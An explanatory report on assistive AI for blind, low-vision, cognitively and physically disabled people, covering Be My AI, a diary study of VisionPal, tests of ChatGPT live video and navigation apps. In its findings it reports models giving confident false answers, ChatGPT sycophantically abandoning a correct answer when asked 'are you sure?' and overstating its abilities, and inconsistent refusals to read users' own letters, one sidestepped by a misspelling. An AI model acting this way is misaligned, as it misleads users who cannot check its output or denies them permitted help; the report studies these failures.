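# Assistive AI for people with low vision, cognitive difficulties or limited movement: benefits, failures and evaluation

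## What is assistive AI, and whom does it serve?

Assistive AI is artificial intelligence that disabled people use for tasks their disability would otherwise make slow, tiring or impossible. For example, a blind person can photograph a medicine box and hear the label read aloud, and a person who cannot move their hands can dictate a letter or type it with their eyes. Some of these programs come from companies that build for disabled people, while others are general chatbots that disabled people have started using. All of them make mistakes, and the people who rely on a tool the most are often the least able to check its output.

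### Assistive technology and accessibility

Assistive technology is technology intended to "increase, maintain, or improve the functional capabilities of people with ...", according to a US legal definition quoted in *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026). The category is much older and broader than AI. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Assistive technology* (2024) lists wheelchairs, glasses and white canes alongside speech recognition and time-management software, so its estimate that more than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product doesn't measure demand for AI. The fact sheet also reports that most users rely on more than one product, which means a new AI tool usually has to work alongside something else. Access ranges from as little as 3% of those in need in some low-income countries to 90% in some rich ones.

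Accessibility is a quality of ordinary products. *Introduction to Web Accessibility*, a guide from W3C, the consortium that writes the web's technical standards, uses the word for websites and tools designed so that disabled people can use them. The law requires this in many situations. Accessibility and assistive technology depend on each other. For example, a web developer makes a picture accessible by attaching a short written description, known as alt text, and a blind visitor's screen reader, an assistive technology, reads it aloud. Without alt text, the screen reader has no description to read.

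AI has started to fill such gaps. In *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. Seven of them used it on social media pictures that had no alt text. This helps the app's user, but the picture remains inaccessible to the next visitor, and the user gets a model's guess instead of a description by someone who knew what the picture was for.

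General chatbots don't fit older definitions of assistive technology well. WHO's *Improving access to Assistive Technology* says the primary purpose of an assistive product is to maintain or improve a person's functioning and independence, and nobody built the big chatbots primarily for that. How a person uses a chatbot is a better guide to whether it is assistive than the purpose it was built for. The same chatbot may be a convenience to one person and another person's only private way of reading their letters. The line between assistive and general products was already blurred before chatbots because, as W3C's *Tools and Techniques* points out, standard phones, browsers and operating systems increasingly include accessibility features.

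### Low vision, cognitive difficulties and limited movement

Low vision means sight loss that glasses cannot fully correct but that leaves some useful sight. Most people with visual disabilities have low vision rather than blindness, and what they can see varies enormously, according to W3C's *Visual in Diverse Abilities and Barriers*. Some see the whole page as a blur, some see only at the edges of their visual field, and some read comfortably unless the light is too bright. Some use magnification software, which enlarges everything on the screen but shows only a small part at a time, so they have to keep track of where that part is on the screen. Others increase the text size in the browser, but on badly built pages the enlarged lines can overlap. Blind people, and some people with low vision, use a screen reader, which is software that turns what is on the screen into speech or braille.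 They operate it mainly by keyboard or gestures.

Many studies group these users together as blind and low-vision (BLV) people. This hides a difference that matters for AI, which is that people with low vision can sometimes use their remaining sight to check what an app tells them. In *VizWiz*, a 2010 paper on a phone app, Bigham, Jayant and colleagues asked four totally blind people and three with low vision to find a particular cereal box on a shelf of fifteen. All of them had audio cues from the app, and some also shook the boxes or relied on knowing their size, but the participants with low vision could use the colours too. Someone who can see that a box is red may notice if an app calls it blue, but may not be able to tell if it misreads a line of small print.

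"Cognitive difficulties" covers conditions that have little in common. W3C's *Cognitive and learning in Diverse Abilities and Barriers* describes dementia as memory loss with trouble concentrating, following a conversation or finding a word. People with an intellectual disability learn more slowly or struggle with complex ideas. A brain injury can impair planning, memory or speech at any age, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) makes it hard to stay on a single task. A condition often affects only some abilities, so a person with dyslexia may struggle with words but not with equations. The tools vary accordingly and include text-to-speech that highlights each phrase as it plays, password managers, added symbols, and settings that stop a page from moving or flashing.

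Many of these users struggle with cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. They become overloaded when a task demands more than they can give at that moment. Long forms, time-outs and passwords that rely on memory all make overload more likely, even for people without a diagnosis. W3C's list includes the ordinary forgetfulness of healthy ageing, and a recently bereaved person trying to finish a pension form before the page times out may need the same help as someone with a brain injury. These difficulties also make it hard for users to check an AI's work. People usually ask a chatbot to simplify a letter because the original was too hard, but they would have to read the original to check the simplified version.

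Limited movement ranges from a tremor or arthritic fingers to paralysis of all four limbs. Speech recognition lets a person dictate text or give commands such as "click send email". Such a command works reliably only if the button's name in the code matches its name on the screen. Eye tracking follows the user's gaze to move the pointer, and W3C's *Input* describes systems that treat a blink as a click. Disability World (2026) describes the pointer as a cone about one degree wide that drifts and jitters. People who can make only one dependable movement often use a switch. A highlight moves across the options on the screen, and the user activates the switch when it reaches the right one. According to W3C's *Physical in Diverse Abilities and Barriers*, the switch may respond to a foot, a shoulder or a breath through a tube ("sip-and-puff"). Word prediction saves some of this effort by offering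 likely words to choose from. People whose condition also affects their speech may use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), meaning tools and methods that supplement or replace speech, such as a tablet that speaks typed words.

Most people in this last group can see when a tool has made a mistake but have difficulty correcting it. A typist can delete a wrongly predicted word in half a second, while a switch user may have to wait for the highlight to sweep across the screen several times.

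Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Multiple sclerosis, for example, can affect movement, thinking and sight, particularly during relapses. An aid for one impairment can also make another harder to manage. "Stories of Web Users", part of W3C's *How People with Disabilities Use the Web*, includes Elias, an illustrative retiree with low vision, a hand tremor and short-term memory loss. Magnification makes text legible for him but shows less of the page at once, so he has to remember the rest. Speech saves him from reading, but he has to remember what he has heard. Studies that recruit only people with a single impairment exclude users like him.

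### What the models do, and how they go wrong

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. An older technique for reading print, optical character recognition (OCR), finds all the letters in a photograph and returns them. As Bigham and colleagues pointed out in 2010, an OCR program could read out an entire menu, but nobody could ask it for the price of the cheapest salad. A vision-language model can handle that request because it processes the picture and the question together. It produces its answer a fragment of a word at a time, choosing each fragment as a plausible continuation of everything before it. The user can then ask a follow-up question. Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, chief technology officer of Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI, says in OpenAI's promotional page *Be My Eyes* that basic image recognition can name a ball on the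 floor but cannot discuss whether someone might trip over it.

The same way of producing text explains the typical fault, hallucination, which is a statement by a model that its input does not support, such as a dose that is not on the label. The model can produce a plausible continuation even when the photograph is dark or the label is turned away from the camera, and the resulting sentence sounds just as fluent. One blind woman interviewed by Xie and colleagues heard from Be My AI that there was an object behind her. She asked a sighted person, who looked at the picture and found nothing there. *Beyond Visual Perception*, a 2025 study of the same app, records similar invented details, as well as wrong guesses about people's age and gender.

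Instead of giving a bad answer, a model can abstain by refusing to answer or saying that it cannot. Abstaining protects the user when the picture does not contain the answer, but it can also withhold information that any sighted person would get at a glance, so making a model more cautious does not always help the people who rely on it. During the testing of Be My AI in 2023, OpenAI's model sometimes blurred faces or left them out of its descriptions for privacy reasons, and Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the result frustrating and disappointing for blind users.

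A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a spoken or typed request by operating a computer's programs. Ordinary speech recognition requires the user to name each button in turn, whereas an agent lets the user ask for the result. For example, if the user asks it to accept Tuesday's dentist appointment by email, the agent opens the mail program, finds the dentist's message, writes a reply and presses send. For a switch user, one request may replace a hundred selections. But an agent's error can be a wrong action rather than just a wrong description, and a blind user may not learn which button the agent pressed.

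### From VizWiz to AI glasses

The first widely studied service of this kind relied on human workers to answer questions. VizWiz, an app that Bigham and colleagues presented in 2010, let a blind iPhone user take a photograph, speak a question and hear answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. To shorten the wait, the app began recruiting workers as soon as the user started taking a picture. Eleven blind people used it for a week and asked 82 questions. The first answer took 133 seconds on average and was correct in 71 cases (86.6%). Accurate explanations of why a photo could not settle the question counted as correct, which matters because 27 of the photos were inadequate, most of them too dark or too blurred. A later version kept a pool of workers waiting and cut the average to 27 seconds, but only three people tested it, asking 15 questions.

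VizWiz also returned several answers to each question, so users could see when the workers disagreed. AI tools that return a single confident answer don't provide this warning. One participant photographed an oven dial and asked for the temperature. The first worker said it looked like 425 degrees but that the image was difficult to see. The second said 400 and the third 450. The replies were too inconsistent to set the oven by, but the disagreement was a sign that any one of them could be wrong.

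Automatic tools at the time were narrow and expensive. A well-known program for reading print on a phone cost about $1,000. Microsoft's Seeing AI, which reached the iPhone in July 2017, was free. Eadicicco (2017), in *Microsoft’s New iPhone App Helps Blind People ‘See’ What’s Around Them*, reported that it used the phone's camera to detect and describe nearby people, text and objects. Users got answers without involving a stranger, but they could not ask follow-up questions, a limitation that Xie and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of that generation of tools.

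Human help had meanwhile moved to live video. Since 2015 Be My Eyes had connected blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers, who numbered 6.9 million by September 2023, according to the company's *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023). That year the company added OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4 under the name Be My AI. The user takes a picture, receives a detailed description and can then ask questions about it. Be My Eyes' *Introducing* (2023) told users that they could still call a volunteer if the model failed or if they wanted to check its results. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the feature from March to early August. According to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, the test group had grown to 16,000 by September and requested 25,000 descriptions a day. These are the supplier's own figures and show demand, not accuracy; the same document notes that testers reported hallucinations.

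The volunteers still had some advantages over the AI. Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 people (ten blind, four with low vision) who had used Be My AI for at least two months, and five found it poor at describing thermostats. One blind woman gave up on it and called a volunteer, who read the dial as 69, asked what temperature she wanted, and guided her as she turned it to 71. Thirteen years after the VizWiz oven example, dials still required human help, at least with the GPT-4 models of that period, which newer models have since replaced.

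On 25 September 2023, the day Be My Eyes announced the general release, OpenAI published its *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), which describes image input as a capability the company was making broadly available. From then on, a blind person could, like anyone else, give a photograph to a general chatbot instead of using a specialised app. Cameras have since been built into glasses. Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* advertises glasses that describe surroundings, read text, identify objects and call a Be My Eyes volunteer. In August 2026 the company announced a gift of 15,000 pairs to Vision Ireland, Ireland's national sight loss charity. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) quotes the head of its Irish business saying that the glasses "transform the daily lives" of people with sight loss. Meta is describing its own product, so evidence for this claim has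 to come from independent tests.

### A label that the user cannot check

One respondent to a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind asked an AI tool for the directions for a tube of skin medicine. The tool's answer, quoted by Hanuschock and Silverman, was to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent immediately saw that this was wrong and decided to confirm such information with a human in future.

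The mistake was harmless because the respondent knew that the medicine came in a tube and that nobody chews an ointment. Suppose instead that the tool had answered "apply four times a day" when the correct instruction was twice. The respondent would have had no such clue that the answer was wrong. A sighted person can check the label in a second or two, even without suspecting a mistake. Someone with low vision may be able to read it with a magnifier if the print is large enough and has enough contrast. A blind person alone can take another photograph, but the same model may misread it in the same way. Otherwise they must ask a sighted person, and they first need a reason to doubt an answer that sounded plausible. If they don't notice the mistake, they will apply the medicine twice as often as they should. This is an undetected error, a wrong output that the user does not notice before relying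 on it.

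## How well does AI describe surroundings and guide people with low vision?

Vision-language models usually describe a clear photograph correctly. They make many more mistakes when the user asks about a detail, particularly printed text. When researchers tested a general chatbot on live video, it gave poor directions to people walking. Apps built for navigation do better because they use other sensors to locate the user and the path.

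### From photograph to action

Suppose a woman with low vision wants to heat a frozen meal. She can see the box and its colours but can't read the small print. She photographs the box with an app and hears a description. She then asks how long the meal needs in the microwave, hears an answer and sets the timer. Each step can go wrong in a different way.

To photograph a box, a person with low vision has to get the right side into the frame, in focus and without glare, while barely able to see what is on the screen. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind woman who could not get a usable picture of a bottle with Be My AI, although she tried many angles and distances and asked the app how to improve the picture.

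The app then sends the photograph to a vision-language model with a written instruction, called a prompt, that the user never hears. The prompt largely determines whether she gets one sentence or several paragraphs. The description will probably mention a frozen lasagne in a red box, because that stands out, but leave out the heating time.

She then asks for the heating time. The app sends the photograph to the model again, with the conversation so far and her new question. If the time is legible, the model may read it correctly. If it is on the back of the box, the model should ask her to turn the box over, but it may instead give a typical time for frozen lasagne. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) records a similar mistake. A blind woman asked ChatGPT about the calories in a carton of juice, and it answered that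 such drinks typically have 150 to 170 per serving. The cartons in that test had either 35 or 100.

Finally, she sets the timer. She will notice the mistake if the meal is still cold in the middle, but many wrong answers have no such obvious consequence.

### Two weeks of everyday questions

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of errors at these steps. The researchers recruited 20 people, 13 blind and 7 with low vision, who had all used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. Between October and December 2024, each participant spent two weeks using VisionPal, an app the researchers built to resemble those products. It ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers wanted to see what follow-up questions people would ask, so they prompted the model for a single sentence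 that left out anything obvious to a blind person.

After each use, the app offered a short survey about satisfaction, trust, location and purpose. The participants produced 551 entries and completed the survey for 446 of them. About two thirds of the use was at home. One man photographed the kerb to find out whether anyone had collected the furniture he had left there. A Paralympic athlete checked that her guide dog was still beside the treadmill, and eight people photographed their computer screens when their screen readers had failed.

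The researchers compared each first description with its photograph and counted the hallucinations. They found none in 505 of the 550 descriptions they scored (91.8%), one in 41, and two or more in 4. This is a good result, but a description got full marks if it contained nothing false, even if it omitted what the person wanted to know. The descriptions were also only one sentence long, which left few chances for error. In 375 of the 551 entries (68%), the user then asked at least one question.

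Participants asked 626 questions. The researchers excluded questions that could not be answered from the photograph, for example because it was too blurred or the text was out of view. This left 549 questions.

| What VisionPal did | Questions | Share of 549 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 311 | 56.6% |
| Gave a true but incomplete answer | 35 | 6.4% |
| Mixed true and false information | 43 | 7.8% |
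| Gave only false information | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstained | 59 | 10.7% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| Failed to respond for technical reasons | 18 | 3.3% |

The paper's main error figure for VisionPal, 22.2%, combines the two categories of answers with false information (122 questions) and divides by all 549 questions. But 81 of those questions never got an answer. Of the 468 answers VisionPal gave, 122 (26%) were wrong, and this rate is more useful to someone who has just heard an answer. The paper gives the abstention rate as 10.8%, which is off by a tenth of a point because of a rounding error.

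Both percentages exclude the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photographs. A model should decline to answer such questions, but the researchers noticed that VisionPal tended to give confident-sounding answers even when text was unreadable. The error rate across all questions may therefore have been higher. The percentages also count every question equally, so heavy users affect them more, and use varied widely, with one person making 62 entries and another only 5.

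### Reading text went worst

Questions about text and graphics were the most common, making up 156 of the 549. VisionPal abstained on 28 of them and gave false information in reply to 54, which is 34.6% of the 156 questions and 46% of the 118 it answered. The errors included wrong addresses, wrong cooking times and a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

When a model reads text, a small mistake can ruin the whole answer. A description that calls a navy sofa black is still useful, but reading a dose with one wrong digit is worse than not reading it. VisionPal did better on questions about visual features, such as the colour of a shirt, and answered 77% of them correctly. It was correct 68% of the time when people asked it to confirm something and 58% when they asked it to identify an object. About a third of its answers about the location of objects contained errors, although there were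 only 21 such questions.

When the model declined to read text, it was usually because it classed the content as sensitive, which it did inconsistently. Two men with low vision asked VisionPal about their post. It transcribed a whole letter for one, including details of his salary payments, but refused to read similar details for the other. A third participant got past a refusal by accident when he misspelled his request for a description of a man. Users cannot plan for such unpredictable refusals, and the alternative is often to show a private letter to a neighbour.

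Participants nevertheless gave fairly high ratings, averaging 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. The low ratings mostly came from people who had discovered a mistake. For example, a man with low vision asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. VisionPal reported that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it. Without the friend, he would have had no reason to give a low score, so such ratings are a poor measure of accuracy.

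The researchers had also asked participants not to rely on the app alone for critical decisions, and participants knew the team would see their photographs. For both reasons, the diaries may be missing some risky uses.

### How much better than the older software?

The same team's earlier diary study used Microsoft captioning software, which described pictures but could not answer questions. Only 101 of its 316 descriptions (32%) received the top accuracy score. On average, participants rated their satisfaction 2.76 out of 5 and their trust 2.43 out of 4. The newer study's trust score, converted to the same four-point scale, is 3.07.

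The improvement is almost certainly real, but the rise from 32% to 92% exaggerates it. In the earlier study, a description earned the top score by matching how a human would describe the scene. In the later one, it only had to be free of hallucinations, so a dull but true description such as "a box on a table" could pass where it might have failed before. The studies also tested different apps at different times.

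GPT-4o described pictures much better than it answered questions about them. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest this is because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer a helpful-sounding guess to an admission of uncertainty. This is plausible, but the diary study did not test it. Answering questions is also harder than describing pictures, regardless of training, because a description can stick to whatever is easiest to see, whereas a user's question may be about the smallest print on the packet.

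### Be My AI and the long answer

*AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026), an October article in the technology press, reported that Be My AI often gives blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they need. The article covered a University of Maryland study that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues had presented at a conference in April. All 11 participants identified as blind. Four were totally blind and seven were legally blind, a category that includes many people with some remaining sight. They used versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app, first in five laboratory tasks and then in daily life for ten days, for a total of 418 interactions.

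In the diary part, a typical interaction contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. Those 160 words take about a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking pace, although many screen reader users set their speech much faster. The app did not let people ask a question along with the first photograph, so someone looking for her keys had to listen to a description of the room before she could ask about them. Six of the eleven considered this a critical limitation.

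Be My AI's long descriptions probably saved users from having to ask what objects were. Only about 9% of the diary interactions contained such a question, compared with 44% in a sample of questions to the older VizWiz app. VisionPal gave only a single sentence, and one user said that getting all the information out of it felt "like pulling teeth". The best length depends on the task and on how much of a hurry the person is in. People in this study were not in a hurry in 85% of interactions, so the delays may matter more than the diaries suggest.

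Participants learned to steer the app by asking for less detail, explaining what they were trying to do, or breaking a task into smaller questions. One woman who wanted a certain box asked which shelf it was on, counting from the top, and whether anything was in front of it. Another time, she photographed her hand touching a bottle and asked whether to move it left, right, up or down. Most people still preferred to simply ask a question, and some said these techniques did not come naturally.

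In 286 of the 363 diary interactions (79%), participants got what they needed within a few exchanges. Another 53 were fairly short and failed, often because the camera had missed the important part of the scene. The remaining 24 were long struggles with mixed results. Participants judged success themselves, and the researchers found that a few had accepted wrong answers about microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they could not easily check. Users sometimes recognized errors. For example, when Be My AI read the date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the woman holding the bag knew that it could not be that old.

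Be My AI also tended to give positions relative to the picture, such as "top left of the image", which is little use to someone who cannot see the picture. Participants wanted to hear that an object was to the left of their hand, or a few steps from familiar furniture. When one woman told the app that she was blind and could not see what was in the frame, it described the objects around the thing she was looking for. The app generally refused to estimate sizes and distances, even when a man asked it only to guess how deep the snow was.

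### What a visual assistant should do

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that assisting a person is a separate skill from describing a picture. They call it the "visual assistant" skill and propose that it consists of nine behaviours.

Three of these concern the start of a task. The assistant should find out what the user is trying to achieve and leave out anything irrelevant. It should agree with the user on how much detail to give. It should also help the user aim the camera with instructions a blind person can follow, such as turning a can slowly clockwise until a sound plays. Such camera guidance would have helped the woman with the bottle.

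Four more behaviours concern the answer. The assistant should keep to facts, without remarking on how warm or delicious something looks. It should cover everything relevant, adding a caution where it is unsure instead of silently leaving things out. It should state how confident it is, and it should refer the user to a person or a manual when a task is beyond it. The other two behaviours are to take account of what the user can already see, hear or feel, and to warn the user when private details such as an address are in view.

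The list draws on the participants' wishes and on earlier research with human helpers. It is a design proposal, and nobody has yet shown that an app with all nine behaviours makes fewer mistakes. Some of the behaviours will also conflict. A best guess with a caution attached is useful to someone choosing a shirt, but a blind man in the test by Chang and colleagues said that when finding his way around, he would rather have no information than misleading information. Statements of confidence help only if the model is right more often when it expresses more confidence.

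### A human helper and a voice agent look for a stain

Human helpers do many of these things without being asked. To see how, for *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) filmed a blind Danish woman, whom they call Laura, searching for a stain on a blanket. She searched first with a voice agent, a chatbot that talks and receives the phone's camera picture, and a few moments later with an experienced sighted helper over the phone. The researchers transcribed both recordings and analysed every word and movement.

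Both helpers had the same kind of access to the scene, through a phone's camera and microphone. The human could speak up as soon as something came into view, or change the plan in response to what Laura was doing with the blanket. The agent never began a turn because of something in the video, so Laura had to ask. To ask at the right moment, she would have needed to know when the stain was in front of the camera, but she could not see that.

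This comparison uses two recordings of one woman doing one household task, chosen from larger collections of video. It identifies a mechanism but doesn't estimate how much the difference affects time or accuracy. Laura had also already gone over the blanket once when the human began. Still, the finding agrees with what happened in tests of live video. Rudaz and colleagues caution designers who want to copy the human that a helper who speaks up unprompted is also deciding what deserves the blind person's attention.

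### Why guiding is harder than describing

Unlike an object's name, a direction is correct only for a person standing in a certain spot and facing a certain way. "The door is on the left" may be true of the picture, but if the user is holding the phone at an angle to their body, the door may be straight ahead of them. When they turn round, the door is on the opposite side of them, and the model has to register the turn to get the next instruction right.

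Distance is hard to judge from a single photograph because a small box nearby can look the same as a large box farther away. A model can estimate distance from the usual size of familiar things, but the estimate is rough for someone deciding whether to take two steps or four. Some phones have a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance directly with pulses of laser light, but a chatbot that receives only the camera picture cannot use those measurements.

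A delayed answer may describe a junction that the person has already passed. Someone who walks at 1.2 metres per second and waits three seconds for an answer moves 3.6 metres in the meantime. *Enhanced Accessibility for Mobile Indoor Navigation* (2026) cites research on walkers who overshoot their turns because of such delays. According to the paper, the time that blind people take to respond to an instruction depends on their walking speed and personal style, so no single moment for saying "turn left" suits everyone.

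### ChatGPT on live video

In December 2024 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that could talk about a live video feed. Chang and colleagues tested it with eight people, six blind and two with low vision. Two researchers accompanied each participant through nine scenarios in and around a university building. Four involved objects, such as telling spice bottles apart or finding the chocolate with the most cocoa. The other five involved places, and included finding an umbrella in a room, the lift on a corridor and a sheltered bench outdoors. The researchers wanted to observe how people used the tool, so their paper gives examples but no success rates.

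ChatGPT did well when the object was still and the print faced the camera. An 18-year-old man with low vision held up three chocolate bars, and ChatGPT gave the right cocoa content for each. When glare covered a label, ChatGPT told a blind man to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that this helped and read out the text. Live video lets the user correct the aim during the conversation, instead of starting again with a new photograph.

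Every participant tried to get a running description from ChatGPT, and none succeeded. One man asked it to tell him when the main label came into view as he rotated a bottle. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. A blind woman had to ask eighteen times whether ChatGPT could see the umbrella before she found it. This is the same difficulty Laura had with her blanket, but ChatGPT made it worse by assuring several people that it could describe things as they moved.

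The AI's directions were mostly wrong or vague. It reported a staircase behind one woman when there was none. It told another woman, who was facing a wooden door, that the lift should be behind the door. When she asked why, it said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It suggested places that people had already searched and told a woman to turn round when she had just done so. It also asked people to look for signs, even after they had said they were blind.

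Asking "are you sure?" is a natural way to check an AI's answer, but it can cause further errors if the AI simply agrees with the user. ChatGPT correctly identified two bottles held by a blind woman as ruby grapefruit spray. When she asked whether it was sure that the scent was not peppermint citrus, ChatGPT switched to peppermint citrus, said that this was on the label and apologised for its first answer. In Zamiri Zeraati's study, Be My AI corrected a dog bed's price after a user asked whether $699.90 was really $69.99, but the researchers could not tell whether the app had checked the picture again or simply agreed.

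ChatGPT displayed a warning against using the video mode for live navigation, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it. The participants were careful anyway and treated the descriptions as an addition to their own skills. Those who had a cane seldom asked about obstacles it would find, and asked instead about lifts and signs, which it cannot detect.

### Apps built for walking

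A typical navigation app gets a rough position from GPS, takes the route from a map, and uses the camera for a few narrow tasks, such as finding the edge of the pavement, so it does not need to be able to discuss the scene.

Satellite positioning alone often leaves people a few metres from their destination. A sighted person can see the bus stop from there and walk to it, but someone with low vision may not be able to. *Field evaluation of a mobile app for assisting blind and visually impaired* (2023) measured this problem at 20 bus stops in and around Boston. Blind and visually impaired travellers found the stop 52% of the time with Google Maps and 91% of the time with All_Aboard, an app that recognises bus-stop signs through the camera and uses sound to indicate how far away they are.

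Mobilio, a phone app from Harvard, aims to guide users for the whole walk. *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, an August 2026 announcement from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), describes how the app combines the camera, GPS, motion sensors and, on phones that have it, LiDAR. A computer-vision model marks which parts of the camera image are pavement, crossing or road. Raymond Liu, who led the work, trained the model on pictures taken from a pedestrian's viewpoint because most public street datasets come from cars, and models trained on them often misjudge pavements. The app uses the labelled image and sensor data to plan a path, much as a self-driving car does.

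According to Nature Asia (2026), users of the Mobilio app wear the phone on the chest, which keeps the camera pointing roughly where the body is facing. The app guides them with a continuous series of beeps that seem to come from the left or right. It measures how closely each person follows the beeps and adjusts them to suit. Beeps also avoid most of the delay of a spoken sentence.

Fourteen volunteers from a centre for blind people near Boston tried the Mobilio app and Google Maps, each with a white cane. With Mobilio, they finished an outdoor route about 13% faster and touched obstacles on an indoor course about 41% less often. Mobilio was about as reliable as a human guide at getting people to the destination without major errors.

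Google Maps with a cane is a fair comparison for directions, since many blind and low-vision people use them together. It is a weaker comparison for obstacles because Google Maps does not detect them. The 41% therefore mostly shows what Mobilio adds to a cane, and another obstacle detector might do as well. The outdoor path was also planned in advance. The team next intends to test Mobilio in more varied places around Boston and see how it fits into people's habits.

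Two other tests had similar results. *InSight* (2026) compared Apple Maps with two modes of a new app on outdoor routes that visually impaired participants did not know. Participants reached their destinations more often and with less effort using either mode of the app, and the mode that used an internet connection did best. UNav, a New York University app that locates the user by computer vision, was tested against a stronger comparator, directions given in person. NYU Langone Health reports that in an international study, 20 blind and low-vision people took less time, made fewer wrong turns and touched fewer things with their canes when using UNav than when they had received such directions. The affiliations listed in *Evaluating the efficacy of UNav*, by Yang, Tamkittikhun and colleagues, show that UNav's developers ran this evaluation themselves, as Mobilio's developers did for theirs.

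### Finding a cup in a kitchen

GPS is unreliable indoors, so an app there needs another way to work out where it is. *Navigation and Interaction for Blind Users via a Cognitive Architecture* (Romero, Tomasic and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University used spatial anchors, which are digital markers tied to real places. Someone first goes through the building with a phone and attaches anchors to fixed things such as doors. Each anchor can carry a note, for example that a door is glass and opens with a push.

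When a blind visitor arrives, their phone finds its position and orientation, typically to within centimetres, by comparing its camera view with a stored three-dimensional map of the space. The software treats the anchors as points on a network, looks up the distances between them and computes the shortest route. It rescans the surroundings every ten seconds to make sure the anchors are still in the right place.

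Anchors cannot show where people are standing or which chair is free, so a second program detects objects in the live picture. The language models that handle the conversation receive the list of objects and the user's position as text, so they do not have to work these out from a photograph. If an anchor marks a kerb, the system can check whether the object detector also finds one, and can tell the user it is uncertain if the two disagree.

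Directions play at double speed because users soon know the phrases, while answers to questions play at normal speed. GPT-2, a small, fast model, identifies what the user wants. The larger Mistral answers questions, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, interprets scenes. All three models are old by 2026 standards.

The team set four tasks in a real building. In one, the user had to walk from a corridor to a kitchen, find a cup in a cabinet and then find a bottle of water. Adding conversation to the anchors and object detection significantly reduced task time. The experiment compared the full assistant only with simpler versions of itself, so it shows that the parts work well together, but not whether the assistant is better than asking someone at reception. The assistant works only in buildings where somebody has placed the anchors.

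### When some sight remains

People with low vision often want something different from these tools than people who are totally blind do. One of the two participants in the test of ChatGPT's live video was a 58-year-old woman with no sight in her right eye and some in her left. She asked for the front door, and ChatGPT directed her to the glass doors straight ahead. The description was accurate, but she replied that she couldn't necessarily see them and asked for a landmark she might pick up. ChatGPT told her to head for a bright area, and she reached the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in. That direction would not have helped someone who is totally blind.

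She also asked whether ChatGPT could warn her about doors on her right, where she sees nothing. A man with low vision in the diary study similarly wanted VisionPal to supply what he could not see without replacing the sight he had. An app could do this if it had information about the user's field of vision. Users have to give a general chatbot that information themselves, and Chang and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT about a visual impairment seldom changed its answers much.

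Sometimes a camera is enough without AI. In the interviews for *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, two people said they photograph signs and zoom in, which lets them read the actual letters rather than a model's version of them. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) applies the same idea of using remaining sight to walking. It is a field study of a phone app for people with low vision that uses augmented reality, adding graphics to the view of the real scene. The paper argues that tools which only speak or vibrate neglect the sight these users still rely on.

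Spoken guidance can also make it harder to hear traffic. In the second part of *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, one mobility instructor for visually impaired people liked a wristband that vibrates to show direction, because it leaves the user free to listen to the street. The instructors recommended apps mainly for people who were already skilled with a cane or had a guide dog. A cane is still necessary, but it has a short reach and misses obstacles above the waist, which a camera may catch.

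It is hard to say how much better or worse the tools work for people with low vision than for blind people. The diary study's error rates combine results from 13 blind people and 7 with low vision, and Harvard's announcement gives a single result for all 14 walkers. Remaining sight could raise the success rate by helping users aim the camera and notice some mistakes, but it could also reduce the measured benefit because these users can do more without help.

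### Smart glasses and newer models

Glasses with a camera leave both hands free for a cane and a door handle, and the camera turns with the head. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh veterans with visual impairments offered a measure of independence* (2026) describes one new user, 87-year-old Charlie Haley, who was eager to know what the glasses would make it possible to read.

The surface that text is printed on may also affect how well AI reads it. In an older study quoted by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, Granquist and colleagues tested Seeing AI and OrCam, a small camera that clips onto glasses. The tools recognised every word on flat printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Both products used software from before the current vision-language models, so the 13% figure is out of date, but tests of new glasses should still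 include a pill bottle.

The results for conversation are also becoming dated. VisionPal ran on a model from August 2024, and Chang's participants used the live video mode that OpenAI launched that December. Newer models probably misread fewer labels, but we can't tell how many fewer from the diary study's 26%. Other failures came from the way the products were built. A more accurate model would not by itself let a Be My AI user ask a question with the first photograph, and it would not make a voice agent speak up when the stain comes into view.

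## How do users catch errors they cannot see, and what happens when they miss them?

Blind and low-vision people check an AI's answer against other sources, such as the feel of the object, their own knowledge, another photo, another app or a sighted person. These checks catch many mistakes, but in two small studies that counted mistakes, participants missed about half of them even though they were actively checking.

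### Touch, smell and context

In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in autumn 2023 about how they check an app's output. Twenty-five were totally blind (a group that included people who can perceive light) and one had low vision. All 26 used Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI, so most of the mistakes they described came from older software. Their ways of checking are less dated because they depend on the user rather than the model.

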